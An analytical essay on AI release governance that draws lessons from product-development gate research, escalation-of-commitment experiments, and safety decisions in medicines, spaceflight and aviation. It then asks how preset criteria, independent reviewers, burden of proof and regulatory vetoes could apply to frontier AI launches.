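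A deadline would limit the delay, but the law would also have to specify what happens if the regulator misses it. If the company could then release the model, it would have a reason to send its evidence late so that the regulator ran out of time. If the model had to stay on hold, a government could block releases by understaffing the regulator.

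## What gates have achieved in other industries

Legislators deciding whether a regulator should be able to block AI releases can look at industries that have had such regulators for decades. In medicines, spaceflight and aviation, safety objections have stopped powerful organisations in some cases but not others. Ordinary manufacturers have less experience of outside vetoes, but researchers have studied their internal gates more systematically. The results help explain why people approve projects they ought to stop.

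### Do commercial gates work?

*Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance* (Cooper and Edgett, 2012) reports a survey of 211 businesses with median annual sales of $1 billion. Each business rated itself from 0 to 10 on three measures: profit from new products relative to research spending, success against sales targets, and success against profit targets. Best performers were those that scored at least 7 on two measures and at least 4 on the third, and worst performers were those that scored 3 or less on two.

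Ninety per cent of the best performers had a clearly defined process for developing products, compared with 44% of the worst. Eighty-five per cent of the best had written criteria for continuing or stopping a project, compared with about a quarter of the worst. But only 60% of the best performers said they really used their process, and in about half of all the businesses, gate meetings didn't produce decisions.

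These are correlations, and good gates may be a result of success as much as a cause, since a profitable business can afford to run its meetings properly. Respondents also judged both their company's process and its performance, and some of them managed the process. Judging by the published percentages, the best group seems to have had only about 20 businesses, so "85%" would mean 17 of them. Cooper and Edgett also have a stake in the results, because they run the Product Development Institute, which co-sponsored the study and supplied part of the mailing list.

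A bigger limitation for safety is that the study measured sales and profits. A gate that kept a profitable but dangerous product off the market would have made a business look worse.

### Why gates become formalities

To fix gates that never stop a project, Cooper proposes "gates with teeth," where gatekeepers who approve a project must assign people and money to it at the same meeting. Because staff are limited, approving one project means refusing another. This works less well for safety, because an AI company with one flagship model ready to launch isn't choosing between projects.

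Another of Cooper's proposals applies better to AI companies. Project leaders must raise a "red flag" as soon as something goes badly wrong, such as a fall in expected sales or a technical obstacle, and managers may then call an emergency gate meeting. An AI company could count a failed safety test as a red flag, so that managers wouldn't have to wait for the launch review to discuss it.

Even strict gates can fail if skilful people learn to get past them. University at Buffalo's *Decision Gate 4*, a digest of research on product development, describes a drug company where project champions kept winning support despite tough reviews. The company then put "truth seekers", who cared more about evidence, in charge of the early reviews and left the later ones to commercially minded managers. The digest credits the change with better productivity, though this is one company's experience. An AI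 company would probably need truth seekers at the last gate too, because the public is exposed to the product once it passes.

Cooper has since moved towards looser gates. In *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, Cooper and Zhao (2026) complain that teams have come to treat passing the gate as the goal, and spend their time on slides and rehearsals instead of on customers. They also cite a survey in which only 30% of the projects approved for development succeeded in the market. They argue that because gatekeepers are so bad at picking winners, gatekeepers should put less effort into it and instead ask whether there is a good reason not to go ahead. If there isn't, they should approve the project conditionally and learn from customers' reactions.

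That advice is sensible when the worst likely outcome is poor sales, especially now that AI has made prototypes and tests cheap. But it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop a project. The dashboard that Cooper and Zhao suggest for executives tracks schedule, economic value and the likelihood of success, but not harm. A company that copied this system for an AI model would need a separate safety gate that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

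### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to continue a failing project because of an earlier commitment to it. *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process* (Schmidt, 1996) tested for this tendency in 285 businesspeople from executive MBA programmes. Each made decisions at three reviews of an imaginary product with poor prospects. Some read that they were personally responsible for starting the project and others that they were not, but all saw the same forecasts.

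At the first review, 84% of the people responsible for the project chose to continue, compared with 69% of the others. At the second review, 43% continued with a highly innovative product, compared with 30% for a less innovative one. By the third review, neither responsibility nor novelty made a significant difference. The credibility of the person supplying the forecasts had no effect at any stage, which is discouraging for a company that hopes a respected red team will be harder to ignore.

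*Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, by Schmidt and Calantone, compared innovative and incremental products in an experiment. Their 2002 paper again found that managers who had started a project were more committed to it. Frontier AI models combine the two risk factors, since they are highly innovative and the executives who decide on the launch have usually also approved the training.

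*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) suggests that giving the launch decision to somebody else may not be a sufficient remedy. In its experiment, 142 MBA students and middle managers considered an improved valve for lorries. One group decided whether to launch it and then became responsible for it. The other only gave opinions about its prospects and then worked on something else. Two years later in the scenario, both groups learned that the valve had sold badly and had a production fault nobody could correct. The figures showed that the company would do better to withdraw it and sell the equipment.

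Of the 130 people whose answers the researchers analysed, 68 (52%) kept the valve on the market. Once the researchers accounted for what people believed about the valve, having made the original decision no longer had a significant effect on this choice. Early optimism mattered instead, because people who began with a favourable view interpreted the bad news too positively. They also changed how much weight they gave each factor, raising it when the news about that factor was good and lowering it when the news was bad.

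This is a problem for companies that treat safety as a weighted criterion, because they may change the weights once they see the results. It also means that even a reviewer who is independent of the launch team can be biased by months of hearing how good the model will be.

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested five remedies for senior executives' bias toward continuing failing products. Better information did little, and neither did asking executives to write their own stopping rule at launch, which some later ignored. A stopping rule set for them in advance worked better, and bringing in a new decision-maker worked slightly better still. None of the remedies removed the bias completely. AI companies' safety frameworks look more like the rules executives wrote for themselves, and some companies have relaxed their frameworks when they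 became inconvenient.

Not every experiment has found the effect. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) found little sign of it among 365 people in seven comparisons. But it tested whether managers would rather reinvest in projects that are doing badly than in those doing well. Managers could lack that preference and still be slow to drop a failing project. All these studies used imaginary products, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to real boardrooms, where careers and money are at stake.

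Strict rules also have drawbacks. Sethi and Iqbal surveyed 120 projects for *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products* (2008) and found that repeated, strictly enforced criteria made projects less flexible. Inflexible teams learned less, particularly when technology was changing fast, and novel products then did worse in the market. Letting projects through conditionally did not solve the problem.

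AI models are novel products in a fast-changing field, so this is a serious warning against judging them by a long list of fixed requirements. It is a weaker argument against a few firm safety limits, because a rule that a model must not help people make nerve agents leaves its developers free to change almost everything else.

### Medicines

Drug companies have internal gates between phases of clinical trials, and government regulators are the final gate. In *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004), Guedj and Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drugs to see which companies dropped weak ones. They compared mature firms with early-stage firms, which had not yet successfully developed a drug and usually had only one or two in trials.

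Early-stage firms moved 61% of their drugs from Phase I, which mainly tests safety, to Phase II, which also tests whether the drug works. Mature firms moved 45%. The early-stage firms' drugs then shrank tumours in 6% of patients, compared with 12% for mature firms' drugs. Early-stage firms took 14% of these drugs on to the large Phase III trials, compared with 35% for mature firms. Early-stage firms with plenty of cash were the least selective. They advanced 76% of their drugs to Phase II, and one of those 31 drugs reached Phase III.

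Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers with only one promising drug are reluctant to abandon it because they would lose their project and perhaps their company. That is plausible but can't fully explain the results. About eight of every 100 Phase I drugs from early-stage firms reached Phase III, compared with 16 of every 100 from mature firms. If both groups had started with equally good drugs, a laxer first gate would have let through at least as many eventual successes. The early-stage firms probably also had weaker drugs or were worse at testing them. Firms also choose which compounds to test partly for commercial reasons, a problem that *A Breath of Fresh Air?* tries to correct for in its analysis of more than 3,000 drug projects.

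By the same reasoning, an AI company that depends on one family of models should find it harder to hold back a launch than a company with many other products. But Google and Microsoft had plenty of other income when they launched Bard and the new Bing, so the record is mixed.

In medicine, a company's reluctance to drop a weak drug does limited harm to the public, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can block its sale. The agency had less power in 1960, when Merrell applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative. A drug could then go on sale if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer reviewing the application, kept finding it incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. Merrell complained to her superiors, but she was still refusing when doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects in late 1961.

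Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962 and required companies to show that a drug works. It also tightened the rules on trials, because Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients. People had received the product before anyone approved it, as with Microsoft's test of Bing in India. Today a company must notify the FDA and wait 30 days before first testing a new drug on people, and the agency can order a hold during that time.

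Companies must also choose a trial's main endpoint, the result that will count as success, before they see the data. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials funded by the US government's heart institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, after researchers had begun registering their endpoints publicly. The size of the drop suggests that many earlier researchers had chosen what counted as success after seeing the data, although existing treatments had also improved, which made it harder for new ones to show a benefit.

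A limit fixed beforehand can stop even an expensive project. In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a heart drug on which it had spent about $800 million, in some 15,000 patients. An independent board monitoring the trial found 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 among the others, a difference that crossed a limit set in advance. The board recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer ended the whole programme on December 2, two days after its chief executive had praised the drug to investors. The board had no legal power over Pfizer, but continuing would have meant giving patients a drug that the board had just linked to extra deaths.

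The FDA's preset standard for Covid-19 vaccines came under more political pressure. In 2020 the agency wanted companies to follow at least half of their trial volunteers for two months after the last dose, which made approval before the November presidential election very unlikely. The White House held up the guidance, but the FDA published the requirement in October in papers for its advisers. President Trump called it a "political hit job". The companies waited for the data, and the FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine only 21 days after the company applied.

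An outside regulator can also relax its own standard. In 2019 Biogen stopped two trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because an early analysis predicted failure. It later argued that fuller data from one trial showed a benefit. None of the FDA's 11 outside advisers accepted that trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. The agency still approved the drug in 2021 based on a different measure, its removal of a protein from the brain. Three advisers resigned, and Biogen has since withdrawn the drug.

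### Spaceflight

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints, and wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Their evidence was incomplete. The rings had been damaged most on that launch, but they had also been damaged on a much warmer one, and the engineers had not charted the flights without damage.

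NASA managers criticized Thiokol's recommendation not to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, where one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They then withdrew their objection. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that Thiokol had changed its position to please a major customer. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that the engineers had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when normally the people who wanted to launch had to prove it safe. The senior officials who gave final approval never heard about the dispute. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

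Foam struck the space shuttle Columbia's wing at launch in 2003, and engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers turned them down, and all seven astronauts died when the damaged wing failed on re-entry. The accident board found that engineers had again had to prove that something was unsafe, a reversal of the usual requirement to prove that it was safe. It recommended an independent technical authority, with its own budget and no responsibility for cost or schedule, to set safety requirements and control every exception to them.

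NASA set up a version of this, but without a veto. In June 2006, before a flight of the shuttle Discovery, the chief engineer and the chief safety officer both recorded a "no-go" because foam might break off again. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two officers did not fight the decision, because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged. Discovery flew safely. The new structure ensured that the person accepting the risk knew about the objections and had to defend the decision publicly, which had not happened in 1986.

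In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Five of its thrusters failed as it approached, and it leaked helium. Boeing argued that its tests showed the capsule could bring the astronauts home safely. NASA's engineers were less sure that they understood the fault, and in August the agency decided to send Starliner back empty. It landed without serious trouble in September, and the astronauts came home the following March in a SpaceX capsule.

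That safe landing doesn't show that NASA was wrong, since a capsule with a one-in-50 chance of killing its crew would usually land safely too. NASA had put the burden of proof on Boeing, and Boeing hadn't met it. NASA also had another way to bring the astronauts back, which made refusing much easier.

NASA's later investigation, published in February 2026, was far more critical. It classed the flight as a "Type A" mishap, the most serious category. Starliner had also had thruster problems on its uncrewed flights in 2019 and 2022, and engineers had not fully worked out the causes before astronauts went aboard. The investigators found that NASA's wish for a second company able to carry crews had influenced its judgement, and that arguments over the return had become unprofessional. Jared Isaacman, the administrator by then, said the failures of leadership and decision-making troubled him more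 than the hardware problems. The gate before the return worked, since NASA refused to bring the astronauts home in Starliner, but that refusal was necessary only because NASA had approved the launch of a capsule with a known weakness.

### Aviation

Aircraft makers need a certificate from a regulator before they can sell a new model. In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected company employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The agency has too few specialists to examine every part of an airliner, and the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. The arrangement worked for decades, and the safety record under it has been excellent.

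The FAA's review failed with Boeing's 737 MAX, which it certified in 2017. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down automatically. Boeing first described a version that could move the tail's stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time, then increased this to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA staff did not learn of the change, so they assessed a weaker system than the one that flew. The software also relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings from it led to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

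Congressional investigators obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did work for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey didn't measure how often pressure changed a safety decision, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Even so, these employees were supposed to act as the regulator while Boeing controlled their pay and promotion.

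The FAA's own staff did not always do better. In one case the investigators described, FAA managers sided with Boeing against several of the agency's specialists, who wanted stronger protection for the rudder cables. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nothing changed. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft within a day, and the FAA was one of the last major regulators to follow.

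After grounding the MAX, the FAA refused to rush its return to service. In December 2019 the agency's head, Steve Dickson, told Boeing that the company's target date for the return was unrealistic and looked like an attempt to rush the FAA. The FAA also took back the job of approving each new MAX for delivery. The aircraft stayed out of service in the US for 20 months, although the delay cost Boeing billions of dollars.

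### When a safety objection holds

Four conditions appear repeatedly in these cases, although few of the successful refusals met all of them.

| Decision | Standard fixed beforehand | Reviewers independent of those who wanted to go ahead | Who had to prove their case | Outside body able to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986: launched | Disputed the night before | No | The objectors | No |
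| Torcetrapib, 2006: stopped | Yes | Yes | Nobody; the preset limit settled it | Yes, though Pfizer acted first |
| 737 MAX, 2017: certified | Yes, but the design changed | Partly | Boeing, often to its own staff | Yes, but it delegated much of the work |
| 737 MAX, 2019–20: kept grounded | Partly | Yes | Boeing | Yes |
| Covid-19 vaccines, 2020: held until the data came in | Yes | Yes | The companies | Yes |
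| Starliner's return, 2024: crew kept off | Partly | Yes, from Boeing | Boeing | Yes |

A few famous cases can't show how much each condition contributes, because the conditions tend to occur together and histories rarely cover the many ordinary launches where reviewers raised a concern and engineers fixed it. But the experiments on escalation provide separate support for two of the conditions, since stopping rules set by someone else and new decision-makers both helped.

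### How far the conditions carry over to AI

**Criteria fixed beforehand** are harder to write for AI than for medicines. A heart trial can count deaths, which everyone agrees matter. Someone reviewing an AI model usually has a test score whose connection to real harm is uncertain, and a better model may make the test obsolete within months. There are also few agreed standards. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems but sets no pass mark for releasing a model.

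A company could still give its pass marks to an outside evaluator before it sees a model's results, and apply any changes only to the next model. This would stop the company from setting its standard at the same time as it judges a model against it, which is what OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

Safety review before release can work even for products that change often. Under guidance the FDA finalized in late 2024, a manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can get advance approval for a plan of future changes. The plan specifies what may change, how the company will test each change and what result the change must achieve. Only changes outside the plan need a new application. A similar plan for a chatbot could cover routine changes to its tone, while a new ability to control a user's computer would need a full review. The history of MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX,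 shows that such a plan would work only if the company reported changes honestly.

Separate reporting lines carry over most easily because they don't depend on the technology. An AI company could give its safety reviewers their own budget and let only the board dismiss them. If their pay included shares, that would have to change too. The findings of Biyalogorsky and colleagues also suggest including at least one reviewer who has had no part in the project and has not heard the case for it.

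**The burden of proof** matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was before the Challenger launch. Suppose a company has 100 models ready to launch, of which ten are dangerous. Tests show that 60 of the models are safe and three are dangerous, leaving 37 in doubt. If objectors must prove danger, the company launches 97 models, seven of them dangerous. If the launch team must prove safety, the company launches 60 models, none of them dangerous, but holds back 30 safe ones.

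The better rule depends on the harm. Holding back 30 safe products to avoid releasing seven rude chatbots would be foolish, but sensible if any of the seven might help someone start an epidemic. No company can prove that a model is completely safe, so the rule also has to state how much evidence is enough. Otherwise a determined reviewer could block everything, and executives would soon find a way around the rule.

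**An outside body that can refuse approval** needs staff who understand the product as well as its makers do. The FAA delegated work to Boeing largely because it lacked such staff, and an AI regulator would also struggle to hire them, since AI companies pay far more than governments. More funding can help. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for targets for review times. Critics think the fees have made the agency too friendly to the industry, but the fees have also made its reviews much faster.

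Standard drug reviews take most of a year, and an AI company might replace its model several times in that period. The vaccine authorisation shows that a regulator can make a major decision in three weeks when it has agreed the standard with companies months earlier and has enough staff ready. An AI regulator would probably still have to limit full reviews to large advances in capability and rely on approved plans for smaller changes.

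The outside evaluators now working inside AI companies come from independent organisations but have no power to refuse a release, whereas Boeing's delegated staff had some of the regulator's power without its independence. A law could combine independence with that power by letting evaluators who don't depend on the company for their income place a temporary hold on a release, which a regulator would have to confirm or lift within a few days.

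An organization can also sustain a refusal more easily when it has an alternative. NASA had SpaceX's capsule, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A company can prepare for a refusal by keeping its previous model running and not promising customers a date for the next one.
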